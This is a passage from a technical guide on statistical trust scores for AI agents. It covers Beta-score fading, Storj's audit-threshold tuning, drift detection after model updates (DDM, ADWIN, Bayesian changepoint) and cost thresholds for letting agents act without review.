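The calculations below fade evidence with each result, but an operator who prefers a half-life can convert it to λ. If a category gets r results a day and the half-life is h days, λ is 2^(−1/(rh)). With a half-life of 30 days, λ is about 0.9995 for 50 support tickets a day and 0.92 for two emails a week.

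### Noise and delay

Suppose an agent's success rate p is steady and its record is so long that the starting counts hardly matter. The score is then a weighted average of the results. The newest has weight 1−λ, the one before it (1−λ)λ, the one before that (1−λ)λ², and so on. A single result has variance p(1−p). When independent results are added together, each one contributes its variance times the square of its weight, so the variance of the score is

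p(1−p) × (1−λ)² × (1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …) = p(1−p)(1−λ)/(1+λ)

A plain average of n results has variance p(1−p)/n. The faded score has the same variance as a plain average of (1+λ)/(1−λ) results, which is 39 for λ = 0.95 and 199 for λ = 0.99. Both are almost twice the memory lengths of 20 and 100, because the score draws on several hundred results at small weights instead of 20 or 100 at full weight. As long as the agent doesn't change, its Beta distribution is about 1.4 times as wide as the actual spread of the score.

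Now suppose the success rate suddenly changes from p₀ to p₁. After k more results, the evidence from before the change still has a share λ^k of the total weight, so the score is on average

p₁ + (p₀ − p₁) × λ^k

The table applies both formulas to an agent that has succeeded 98% of the time and needs a score of at least 0.90 to act alone. The random error is the standard deviation of the score before any change. The last row assumes 1,000 earlier results, all weighted equally.

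| λ | Random error | Results before the score crosses 0.90, if the success rate falls to 0.80 | Failures in a row that take the score from 0.98 to below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.022 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 59 | 9 |
| 0.999 | 0.003 | 588 | 86 |
| 1 (no fading) | 0.004 | 800 | 89 |

The delay grows in proportion to the memory length, but the random error shrinks only with the square root of that length, so halving the error makes the delay about four times as long. Without fading, the delay grows with the number of earlier results, and after 10,000 of them it would be 8,000 results.

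The last column shows the drawback of letting evidence fade quickly. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time fails twice in a row about once every 2,500 tasks. With λ = 0.95, the agent can then lose the right to act alone, even though it is as reliable as before. The same can happen when a few successes separate the two failures.

Collecting 59 results takes just over a day at 50 tickets a day, but almost seven months at two emails a week. A change detector, which discards old evidence only after a suspicious run of results, eases this trade-off but doesn't remove it, because it also has to distinguish bad luck from a real decline.

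### How much a fading record can prove

Because the memory length M limits the evidence a fading score can hold, an endless run of successes takes it from Beta(1, 1) only as far as Beta(M+1, 1), provided that the starting counts don't fade. The lower bound on the agent's success rate then approaches

0.05^(1/(M+1))

and never exceeds it. The trust score has a limit as well, (M+1)/(M+2).

| λ | Memory length | Highest possible lower bound | Highest possible trust score |
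|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.501 | 0.813 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.762 | 0.917 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.867 | 0.955 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.971 | 0.990 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

Jøsang and Ismail used the first two values in their simulations. With λ = 0.7, even a million successes in a row let an operator conclude only that the agent probably succeeds more often than it fails. With λ = 0.95, no agent can meet a trust threshold of 0.96.

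Getting close to these limits also takes much longer than you would expect from the memory length. Without fading, 98 successes in a row raise the lower bound to 0.97. With λ = 0.99, this takes 362 successes, because each new success adds only slightly more evidence than fades away.

These limits apply to agents that never fail. With λ = 0.99, an agent that succeeds 98% of the time will have a score of about Beta(99, 3), with a lower bound of about 0.94. If the operator requires a lower bound of 0.95, this agent will usually fall short, even though its true success rate is higher than that. For the agent to qualify with average results, the operator needs a memory length of about 150, or λ ≈ 0.9934. If the agent's success rate then dropped to 80%, its score would take about 90 results to fall below 0.90, compared with 59 at λ = 0.99. An operator who can't accept that delay has to lower the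 requirement, so it makes sense to choose the threshold and λ together.

*The Silent Scholar Problem* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) treats the limit as an advantage. It uses a fading Beta distribution, with λ = 0.99 as an example, to describe how sure a language-model agent is of a claim. Because the agent can never become completely sure, it always has a reason to look for new evidence.

Their result holds only if both supporting and contradicting evidence keep arriving. Their rule also fades the starting counts, so a long enough run of successes would remove the limit.

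### When fading makes the score more accurate

If an agent's success rate never changes, fading can only hurt, and after a single large change it clearly helps. Most agents probably fall between these cases. ElSalamouny and colleagues used hidden Markov models to study such agents. In these models, an agent is always in one of several states, each with its own success rate. After every result, it stays in its state or moves to another with fixed probabilities. The observer sees the results but not the states. An agent whose provider sometimes sends its requests to a weaker model would fit this description.

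They derived a formula for the score's error, which is the average squared difference between the Beta score and the true probability that the next result is a success. The formula applies to a very long record. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and doesn't move through its states in a fixed cycle.

Their test case has four states, with success rates of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The agent stays in its current state with a probability they call its stability, and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random. At a stability of 0.25, all four states are equally likely next, whatever the current state. Recent results are then no more informative than older ones, the chance of success is always 0.5, and the error approaches 0 as λ approaches 1. In all their examples with stability below 0.5, the best choice is to weigh the whole record equally.

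Above 0.5, the agent tends to stay in its current state, so its latest results are a better guide to the next one. The table shows the results of their formula for three cases, with the square root taken of each error to put it on the same scale as the score.

| Stability | Average stay in a state | Best λ | Error with the best λ | Error with no fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 results | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
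| 0.99 | 100 results | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 results | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

Fading helps a lot in all three cases, but a poor choice of λ loses much of the benefit. At a stability of 0.999, raising λ from 0.95 to 0.999 increases the error from 0.08 to 0.29. ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that the choice of λ is "highly sensitive and critical", and that fading makes sense only for systems that change state infrequently.

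Few operators will meet an agent that swings between perfection and total failure, but the same method works for milder changes. Suppose an agent alternates between success rates of 0.98 and 0.80 and stays at each for 1,000 tasks on average. Ignoring the starting counts, the error is 0.051 with λ = 0.95, 0.042 with λ = 0.99, 0.074 with λ = 0.999 and 0.090 with no fading. The best λ is about 0.984, which gives a memory of just over 60 results. Any λ from 0.95 to 0.99 has a much smaller error than a plain count, so a moderate mistake in choosing λ does little harm here.

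Buchegger and Le Boudec offer a simpler rule. They set the memory length to m, which gives

λ = 1 − 1/m

where m is roughly the number of results over which the operator believes the agent's behaviour stays the same. ElSalamouny and colleagues object that the rule comes with no method for estimating m.

Even with a good estimate of m, the rule can make the memory too long. In the last example m is 1,000, so the rule gives λ = 0.999 and an error of 0.074, nearly twice the lowest possible. The error is high because a memory as long as the average stay usually includes results from before the last change, and on average those results carry half the weight in the score.

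How much this matters depends on the size of the changes. If the agent alternated between 0.98 and 0.96 instead, old results would be only slightly misleading, and the best memory length would be about 600. An operator who mainly fears a large drop should therefore choose a memory much shorter than m. Anyone with enough past results can replay them with several values of λ, as *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* did with its logs of negotiating language models.

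### How Storj chose its forgetting factor

The cloud storage company Storj has used a fading Beta score for years and has discussed its settings in public. Storj keeps customers' files on computers, called nodes, that belong to independent operators. It audits the nodes by asking for randomly chosen pieces of data, and it permanently removes a node that fails too many audits.

Storj at first judged nodes by their plain success ratios. Storj's *Extending audit/uptime success ratios to a more tuneable reputation model* criticizes these ratios because they leave nothing to adjust and don't show how widely they can vary. In June 2019, Villasana (2019), in *pkg/overlay*, updated the settings for a reputation score in the company's code. The forgetting factor for audits was 0.95, and the cut-off was a score of 0.6.

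These settings surprised an operator whose node Storj had paused. Sasha reported in *Score calculation correct?* that the node had passed 11,891 of 11,906 audits, a failure rate of 0.13%, yet its score was 0.599. A reply on Storj's behalf said the score was working as designed. Storj can send each node only a few audits a day and has to find lost data quickly enough to repair it, so a node may fail 15 audits over a long period but not in a row.

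With λ = 0.95, a node with a long clean record has a success count of 20, and each failure multiplies that count by 0.95. This node's success count was 11.9747, which is 20 × 0.95^10, so it had failed its last ten audits in a row. Its other five failures were so old that they no longer affected the score.

The low score almost certainly reflected a real problem with the node or the audits, because ten failures in a row would practically never happen if each audit had an independent 0.13% chance of failing. A plain success ratio would have hidden the problem, since the node would have needed to fail another 7,913 audits before its ratio fell below 0.6. But the low score couldn't show whether the node had lost its data or had a temporary fault. Storj let the node back in after the complaint.

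The same node's uptime score had the opposite problem. It was exactly 1, even though the node had failed 1,439 of 91,665 uptime checks. The success count of 100 implies a forgetting factor of 0.99, and the failure count had shrunk to about 2 × 10^−21. Storj's rule fades the starting counts along with the evidence, so after roughly 5,000 checks without a failure, the earlier failures no longer affected the score and it had no uncertainty left.

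### The first proposal: heavier failures

In the forum thread *Tuning audit scoring*, an operator called BrightSilence simulated nodes that had lost some of their data. With λ = 0.95, the scores swung so widely that an operator might see a rise and wrongly assume a fault was fixed. Nodes that had lost more than 10% of their data could also survive almost indefinitely.

The variance formula explains both complaints. A node that has lost 15% of its data has an average score of 0.85 and a random error of 0.057. That error is large enough to make faults harder to diagnose, but the cut-off of 0.6 is still more than four times the error below the average. Raising the cut-off alone would have caught more bad nodes, but at λ = 0.95 it would also have caught good nodes that happened to have several failures close together.

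BrightSilence proposed raising λ to 0.999 and changing the value of a failed audit from −1 to −20. In Storj's formula, a result with value v adds (1+v)/2 to α and (1−v)/2 to β. A success has the value 1, so it adds 1 to α and nothing to β. A failure worth −20 would subtract 9.5 from α and add 10.5 to β. If a share q of audits fails, the score then settles at

1 − 10.5q

A node that passes 98% of its audits would therefore score 0.79, which matches BrightSilence's simulation of 100 million audits. If a node failed more than 9.5% of its audits and stayed in the network, its score would eventually become negative.

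Paul Cannon, a Storj engineer, reproduced the simulations and agreed that the settings needed to change, but he rejected the new value for failures. One of the company's data scientists had pointed out that the existing score estimates the chance that a node will pass a random audit, with recent audits counting for more. This makes it easier to check the settings against real nodes and to use the scores in larger models. BrightSilence accepted the objection, which applies to any failure weight. A longer memory with a higher cut-off could achieve the same aim without a failure weight.

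### The second proposal: a moderate memory

Cannon wanted a node with 2% data loss to survive and a node with 4% to fail. In *Tuning audit scoring*, he proposed λ = 0.987 and a cut-off of 0.89, with no disqualifications during a node's first 50 audits. In his simulations of 10,000 audits, all nodes with 2% loss survived, while 25% of nodes with 4% loss and 80% with 5% loss failed. Under the old settings, 1.6% of nodes with 2% loss and 4.3% of nodes with 5% loss failed.

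The starting counts were probably the main cause of the old settings' unfair disqualifications, which Cannon blamed on swings in the score. A new node started with α = 1 and β = 0. If it failed its first audit, its score fell to 0.95/1.95, or 0.49, and it was disqualified. A node with 2% loss has a 2% chance of failing its first audit, and one with 5% loss has a 5% chance, which is close to the simulated disqualification rates. Cannon noticed that most unfair disqualifications happened in the first few audits, and his 50-audit grace period would have prevented them.

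BrightSilence replied in *Tuning audit scoring* that a score with λ = 0.987 would still mislead operators. In a simulation of a node with 4% loss, the score varied across most of the range from 0.89 to 1. He preferred λ = 0.999, which makes the score steady enough to put the cut-off close to the data loss Storj would accept. He ran Cannon's simulation program with two such cut-offs. The last column of the table shows how many failures in a row would disqualify a node with a perfect score.

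| λ | Cut-off | Disqualified with 2% loss | With 4% loss | With 5% loss | Failures in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6% | not reported | 4.3% | 10 |
| 0.987 | 0.89 | 0% | 25% | 80% | 9 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0% | 36.4% | 100% | 52 |
| 0.999 | 0.96 | 0% | 99.8% | not reported | 41 |

With λ = 0.999, the random error in the score is about 0.003 for a node with 2% loss and 0.004 for a node with 4% loss. A cut-off of 0.96 is below the first node's average score of 0.98 by more than six times the random error. The second node's average is exactly 0.96, so its score almost always falls below the cut-off at some point within 10,000 audits. At 3% loss the outcome still depends on chance, and 21.7% of the simulated nodes failed.

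*Tuning audit scoring*, by another Storj engineer, shows that a node that fails every third audit in a regular pattern can keep a score near two thirds and never reach a cut-off of 0.6, whatever the value of λ. The cut-off determines how much data loss Storj tolerates in the long run, while λ determines how far the score strays from the node's true success rate. The less the score strays, the closer Storj can safely set the cut-off to the tolerated level.

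### What Storj adopted

Cannon later repeated his simulations and found no settings that did much better than BrightSilence's. In *Tuning audit scoring*, he planned to use λ = 0.999 and a cut-off of 0.96, start every new node at α = 1,000 and β = 0, and reset all existing nodes to those counts. He dropped the grace period because the high starting count made it unnecessary.

Cannon also wanted a node that suddenly lost all its data to survive more than ten audits but fewer than several hundred. For a node with a perfect score, α+β equals the memory length and stays there, so each failure multiplies the score by λ. After k failures the score is λ^k, and it reaches a cut-off c when

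k = ln(c)/ln(λ)

This gives 9.96 for the old settings, so the tenth failure disqualified the node. For the new settings it gives 40.8, so the node is disqualified on the 41st failure, which Storj rounds to 40. The memory is 50 times as long, but the run of failures that disqualifies a node is only about four times as long, because the node can now lose only 4% of its score instead of 40%.

The new settings are slower to react to a total loss but better at catching partial damage. If a node with a perfect record loses 10% of its data, its average score now falls below the cut-off after 511 audits. Under the old settings, its average score would have settled at 0.90, far above their cut-off of 0.6, so the node would probably have survived for a very long time.

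The starting count of 1,000 would be a poor choice for most AI agents. It treats a newcomer as if it had passed a thousand audits without a failure, and with β = 0 there is no proper Beta distribution from which to calculate a lower bound. Storj can tolerate the risk because it spreads each file over many nodes and can rebuild it when some pieces are missing. An operator who copied the setting would let a new agent act alone from its first task, even on tasks where a mistake can't be repaired.

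BrightSilence's reply to the second proposal quotes log entries from 9 February 2022, so it was written on or after that date. Cannon (2022) wrote the code change in *satellite/reputation* on 11 August, and the copy of the code that includes it is dated 17 August. The change raised the default λ from 0.95 to 0.999 and the default cut-off from 0.6 to 0.96, and it reset the score of every node that Storj had not already disqualified.

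Alexey confirmed in *New audit scoring is live* that the network was using the new settings. On 3 November, Sam (2022) changed the operators' dashboard to show the 96% cut-off (*web/storagenode*). The defaults were still the same in a release of 14 August 2024 (pkg.go.dev, *reputation*, 2024).

A post in *New audit scoring is live* estimates that the range in which luck decides whether a node is disqualified shrank from about 20 percentage points to two. The new settings soon disqualified nodes that the old ones had spared. One operator, who ran dozens of nodes on a single server and had lost more than 4% of the data in the past, had nodes disqualified within four and a half hours.

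Temporary faults remained a problem. Large nodes get more audits, and one operator calculated that 40 audits would take only about ten minutes on his node. If a cable came loose or a disk froze, he might lose the node before he noticed. BrightSilence had already warned that raising λ wouldn't solve this, because the score depends on the number of audits, while an operator needs hours to repair a fault. A λ high enough to give operators of the largest nodes a day for repairs would let small nodes survive for months after losing all their data.

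Cannon's change didn't affect the score for unexplained errors, which Storj records separately from cases where a node reports missing data or sends corrupted data. That score still uses λ = 0.95 and a cut-off of 0.6. Ten unexplained errors in a row suspend a node with a perfect score, but it can return once its score recovers. Storj therefore reacts faster when it can reverse the penalty than when it can't.

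## Respond when the agent or its work changes

Fading removes old evidence at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. But an operator often knows when something has changed, such as when the provider announces a new model, and can adjust the counts at once. If nobody announces the change, the operator can run a detector on the results to look for it.

Researchers call such changes concept drift and sort them by timing. Sudden drift happens between one task and the next, as when a provider swaps models. Gradual drift spreads over many tasks, for example when an agent's memory fills with outdated notes. Recurring drift brings back earlier conditions, such as the unusual invoices that arrive at the end of each quarter. Some learning programs store old classifiers and reuse them when earlier conditions return, as *Evaluating k-NN in the Classification of Data Streams with Concept Drift*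 (2022) explains. An operator can likewise store the counts for each model version and restore them if the provider reverses an update.

The cause of a change determines which old results are still relevant.

| What changed | What to do with the old counts |
|---|---|
| The model | Keep a fraction of the evidence in every category |
| A prompt, tool or memory | Keep a fraction in the categories that depend on it |
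| The tasks | Split the category, since the old results still apply to the old kind of task |
| The reviewers' standards | Judge a sample of old work again by the new standard |

Suppose reviewers approved 190 of an agent's 200 emails and then became stricter. They recheck 50 of the approved emails and now reject five. Applying that 10% rejection rate to all 190 changes the record to 171 successes and 29 failures, and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.85, even though the agent hasn't changed.

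An operator can't tell from a falling score alone whether the agent, the reviewers or the tasks have changed. To test the reviewers, the operator can slip previously approved drafts into the review queue and see whether the reviewers approve them again. To test the agent, the operator can give it stored tasks that it once did well. If neither test shows a change, the new tasks are probably harder.

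### How deployed systems have changed

In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made its Claude models worse for some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Two more faults in late August disrupted how the models choose words, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.

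Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Once the routing error had sent a user's request to the wrong server, the system tended to send follow-up requests there too, so one operator could have seen a sharp decline while another saw none.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in spring 2026 to three changes in the program around the model. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug erased the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and a new instruction to be brief made its code worse. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from that instruction, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo had independently analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent was doing less research before it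 edited code.

These cases came to light because people complained. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues instead checked 189 endpoints, the addresses through which programs use hosted models, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Their method requests a single token (a word or part of one) and compares the probabilities the model gives to the most likely tokens over time. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint. Repeating benchmark questions, roughly as Chen, Zaharia and Zou did in their 2023 study of ChatGPT, would cost $332 a year even with a small set of multiple-choice questions. But the cheaper method detects only that something changed, and the change may have improved the model.

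Many endpoints don't reveal these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) instead look for prompts on which two answers are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can change which one it gives. They tried this on 131 endpoints. Neither method would have caught the 2026 problems in Claude Code if the operator had checked only the model directly through Anthropic's API, because the API was unaffected.

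There is less evidence that agents get worse without any update. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports task success of 87% in stable groups of agents and 51% in groups that have drifted. All its figures come from simulations, so they illustrate how drift might build up but don't measure how often it does.

### Keep part of the record after a known change

After a known change, an operator can keep a fraction κ of the old evidence. If the record holds s successes and f failures, the new counts are

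α = α₀ + κs

β = β₀ + κf

Setting κ = 0 discards the category's old results, and κ = 1 keeps them in full. The statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen call the general method a power prior because it raises the likelihood of the old results to the power κ. Unlike a forgetting factor, κ applies only once, on the day of the change.

Suppose an agent's trust score starts at Beta(1, 1), and the agent has 190 successes and 10 failures when its provider replaces the model. The new version then succeeds at only seven of its first ten tasks.

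| κ | Counts after the change | Score | Lower bound | Counts after ten tasks | Score | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.05 | Beta(8, 4) | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | Beta(39, 3) | 0.93 | 0.85 | Beta(46, 6) | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Beta(191, 11) | 0.95 | 0.92 | Beta(198, 14) | 0.93 | 0.90 |

If the agent needs a score of 0.90 to act alone, three failures in ten tasks are enough to stop it from acting alone when κ = 0.2, but not when κ = 1. With κ = 0, it would have had to stop acting alone on the day of the update, even if the new model was just as good as the old one.

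Past updates can help an operator choose κ. Let σ be the typical change in the success rate after an update, and let p be the success rate over n old results. Two things make the new rate uncertain: the update itself, with variance σ², and the limited old record, with variance of about p(1−p)/n. The Beta distribution with that total variance holds the equivalent of

p(1−p) / (σ² + p(1−p)/n) − 1

results. With p = 0.95, n = 200 and σ = 0.03, this is about 41 results, so κ should be about 0.2. With 2,000 old results it is still only about 50, so κ should be 0.025. A fixed κ therefore keeps too much of a long record, and an operator does better to cap the number of results that survive an update.

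Reducing the counts also raises the uncertainty figure that Schachter uses, so it can replace his separate adjustment for model changes.

Tests of the new version are better evidence than any guess about σ. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design that runs release tests after every change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools. The tests should resemble the operator's own work. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) compared several model versions and found that tests aimed at particular risks can reveal declines that don't show up in overall measures.

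### When the new version is supposed to be better

Keeping an agent's full record after an update can be too optimistic, even when the update is certain to be an improvement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Providers usually describe updates as improvements, and an operator who believes them may think it cautious to keep the full record, because the new agent should do at least as well as the old one.

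For example, suppose the old agent's failure rate was either 0.1% or 10%, and the operator considered each equally likely. The new agent is certainly no worse, and it completes 50 tasks without a failure. If the operator reuses the beliefs about the old agent, this result almost rules out the 10% rate, because an agent with that rate would complete 50 tasks without a failure only 0.5% of the time. The expected failure rate falls to 0.15%.

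But perhaps the update would have turned an agent that fails 10% of the time into one that fails 2% of the time, and left a 0.1% agent unchanged. A 2% agent completes 50 tasks without a failure 36% of the time, so the clean run is much weaker evidence against it. Because the update removed the failure rate that testing could most easily have ruled out, the expected failure rate is now 0.63%, about four times as high, even though the new agent is at least as good as the old one in both cases.

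Littlewood and colleagues calculate how much reusing beliefs about an old system can understate the failure rate of a new one. In one example, the distribution of beliefs about the old system's failure rate has a mean of about one in 1,000. The new system is certainly no worse, and it passes 100,000 tests without a failure. The worst-case estimate for the new system is then 2.63 failures per 100,000 uses, while reusing the old distribution would give 0.89.

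Doubt about whether the new system is an improvement greatly raises the worst-case failure rate. Suppose the old system is known to fail 0.1% of the time, and an assessor is only 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any testing, the worst-case failure rate is about 10%, because there is a 10% chance that the new system is worse, and if it is, it might fail every time. Tests without failures soon lower this figure, but only to a point. In another of the paper's examples, with the same 90% confidence, the estimate never falls below about one in 9,500, however many tests the new system passes.

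The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to work that is assumed to be no harder. The designers of the Ariane 5 rocket wrongly made that assumption when they reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4.

Lowering κ discounts old failures as well as old successes, so it can make the estimate more optimistic after a long clean run by the new agent. For high-stakes work, a simple precaution is to calculate the lower bound with both κ = 0 and κ = 1 and use the lower result.

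### Detect a rising failure rate

When nobody announces a change, the operator has to find it in the results. The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, from Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, watches for a rise in the failure rate. After n results with a failure rate of q, it calculates the standard error

e = √(q(1−q)/n)

and remembers the values of q and e at the point where q + e was lowest. It gives a warning when

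q + e ≥ q_min + 2e_min

and declares drift when

q + e ≥ q_min + 3e_min

DDM then discards everything from before the warning. If the failure rate falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the record.

Suppose an agent has failed at 5 of its first 100 tasks, so q_min is 0.05 and e_min is 0.022. The warning level is 0.094 and the drift level is 0.115. If the agent then starts to fail at a steady rate of exactly 20%, DDM reaches the warning level after about 16 more tasks and declares drift after about 38 in total. Counting only the results since the warning, starting from Beta(1, 1), gives a score of about 0.78, while the plain count still gives 0.90.

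The delay grows with the record, but more slowly than for a plain count. With the same failure rates, DDM needs about 98 results after a record of 1,000 and about 296 after a record of 10,000.

DDM works poorly for very reliable agents. If an agent hasn't failed yet, q_min and e_min are both 0, so the first failure triggers a drift signal. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 74% chance of starting with 30 clean results. Calculating q as β/(α+β) fixes this. If an agent starts at Beta(1, 1) and has 30 clean results, its first failure triggers only a warning, though a second in a row still triggers a drift signal.

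In one test of DDM, Gama and colleagues trained a decision tree on a record of Australian electricity prices with 45,312 entries to predict how prices would move on the last day. The error rate was 18.7% when they trained on all the data, 12.5% when they trained on the last year, and 10.4% when they trained on the stretch that DDM selected. That matched the lowest error rate they could find by using the correct answers to search for the best stretch. A trust score doesn't need retraining, but its operator must also choose which results to keep.

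### Let the window adjust its own length

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, also notices improvements. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that nobody has to guess in advance how quickly conditions change. It keeps a window of recent results, which grows while nothing changes. After each result, it considers every way to cut the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. If the success rates of the two parts differ by more than

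√( ln(4n/c) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

it drops the oldest results and checks again. Here n is the length of the whole window and c is the false-alarm probability that the operator accepts.

The trust score is then an ordinary count of the results in the window. ADWIN allows a smaller difference when the window is long, so it can detect subtle changes if it has enough data.

ADWIN is slow because it strictly controls false alarms. With c = 0.05 and 1,000 old results at a success rate of 0.95, it needs about 350 new results to detect a fall to 0.80, compared with 98 for DDM. With a tighter formula that also uses the variance of the results, ADWIN needs about half as many.

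### Consider every possible change point

DDM and ADWIN either keep old results or drop them. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid that choice by giving a probability to every possible run length, the number of results since the last change. The method needs one extra setting, the hazard H, which is the probability of a change between one task and the next. For an agent's trust score it works as follows:

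1. For each possible run length, keep a separate pair of counts that includes only the results in that run.
2. When a result arrives, calculate its probability under each pair, which is α/(α+β) for a success and β/(α+β) for a failure.
3. Multiply the probability of each run length by that figure.
4. Pass a share 1−H of each product to a run that is one result longer. Add up the remaining shares to get the probability that the next task starts a new run.
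5. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and add the result to each pair of counts.

The trust score is the average of all the pairs' means, weighted by the probabilities of their run lengths. The number of pairs grows with the record, but a program can drop pairs with negligible probability.

The table shows an agent that succeeds 20 times and then fails three times. Every run starts from Beta(1, 1) with H = 0.01, and the fading score uses λ = 0.95.

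| Results so far | Probability of no change yet | Change-point score | Fading score | Plain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 successes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| then 1 failure | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| then 2 failures | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| then 3 failures | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Two failures in a row have a probability of 1/22 × 2/23, or 0.4%, if the original run is continuing, and 1/2 × 2/3, or 33%, if a new run has just begun. The failures are therefore 84 times as likely if a new run has begun, which nearly offsets the low prior probability of a change at that exact point.

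The change-point score also recovers sooner from an isolated failure. If the agent fails once and then succeeds twice, the change-point score returns to 0.90, while the fading score is 0.88.

The speed depends on H. With H = 0.001, the probability of no change after two failures is 0.88 instead of 0.40. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues measured about 2.2 changes a year in endpoints at the hosting company Fireworks, which gives a rough starting point for H. At that rate, H would be about 1/8,300 for a category with 50 tasks a day and 1/47 for one with two a week. An operator who also changes prompts and tools should set H higher.

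Adams and MacKay assume that the success rate after a change is independent of the rate before it. Three failures therefore lower the score to 0.33, even though few updates turn a good agent into one that usually fails. If most updates are mild, an operator can start each new run from a stronger prior, such as the counts that remain after partial carry-over, so that the score falls less after each failure.

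### False alarms, late results and quiet categories

Gama and colleagues describe DDM's drift level as 99% confidence, but that figure applies to a single comparison. DDM compares the agent with its best past performance after every result, so the chance of a false alarm over a long record is much higher than 1%. Tracking many categories makes the problem worse. If a detector raises one false alarm per 1,000 results, an operator with 20 categories and 50 results a day in each will get an average of one a day, and will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

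An operator can make false alarms less disruptive by deciding separately whether to supervise the agent and whether to discard its old counts. When a detector raises an alarm, the operator can return the agent to supervised work immediately and keep the old counts in storage. If the next 20 or 30 reviewed tasks go well, the operator restores the old counts.

Late results delay every detector that relies on them. If an operator learns after two weeks whether each ticket reached the right team, an agent that sorts 50 tickets a day will have sorted 700 more before the first bad result arrives. Late results can also cause false alarms. Customers may complain within a day, but the operator counts silence as a success only after a month, so the newest tasks always seem to have gone badly. To avoid this, the detector should wait until all the results for a batch of tasks are in, and process them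 in the order the agent did the tasks. Checks on the model itself, like those of Chauvin and colleagues, need no results from the agent's tasks and can raise an alarm within hours.

In categories with few results, detectors may respond too late to help. DDM's approximation requires more than 30 results, which takes about 15 weeks at two emails a week. After 20 successes in a row, ADWIN with c = 0.05 needs five consecutive failures to detect a change. Small declines take even longer to detect. If an agent's success rate falls from 0.95 to 0.92 after 1,000 results, DDM needs about 1,000 more results to detect the drop, which would take almost ten years at two emails a week.

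Combining categories helps when the suspected cause, such as a new model, would affect all of them. Suppose ten quiet categories produce 80 results in a month, and each category has an expected success rate of 0.95. The operator should expect four failures. Twelve failures would mean only one or two in most categories, but the chance of twelve in total would be less than one in 1,000 if nothing had changed. An operator who saw twelve could reduce the old evidence in all ten categories.

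### Choose a detector, fading or both

A change detector can replace fading when changes are sudden and rare and results arrive quickly. Evidence then accumulates between changes, so an agent with a long clean record can reach a higher lower bound on its success rate than it could if old evidence faded quickly.

Fading works better than change detectors for slow changes and for categories with few new results, because it discounts old evidence whether or not a change has been detected. Detectors can still help with gradual drift, but less dependably. On the one artificial dataset where Gama and colleagues made the change gradual, DDM cut a decision tree's error rate from 20.5% to 10.9%, but a neural network's only from 23.3% to 22.5%.

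For a busy agent whose provider also updates its model, it makes sense to combine a long memory, such as λ = 0.999, for slow drift with a detector for sudden declines and κ for announced updates. The detector should use the original results, because DDM's standard error depends on the actual number of results.

A reset should never give an agent more autonomy. Like fading, it can raise a bad score towards 0.50 without any new successes, and it does so all at once. DDM partly avoids this by keeping the results since the warning, but an operator should also hold the agent at its old autonomy level or a lower one until new results justify a higher one.

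## Grant and withdraw autonomy, and keep checking results

Whether an agent may act without review depends on its score and on what a mistake would cost. If having a person check an email costs $2, an operator who would lose $50 from a bad email can let the agent send without review at a lower score than an operator who would lose $5,000.

### When a review costs more than it saves

Let c be the cost of a review, L the loss from a failure that nobody catches, and p the probability that the next task succeeds. If reviewers catch every failure, skipping the review saves c but adds an expected loss of (1−p)L. Skipping is therefore cheaper when

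p > 1 − c/L

If a review costs $2, the threshold is 0.96 when a failure costs $50 and 0.9996 when a failure costs $5,000. The failure cost, L, should include only the extra harm from missing the failure, because someone has to redo a bad email whether or not a review catches it.

This is a form of Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold p is on, so an operator doesn't need to find out whether an agent succeeds 97% or 99% of the time if both rates are above the threshold. But p must be a real probability, so the operator can't apply the rule to a score that has been lowered by giving failures extra weight.

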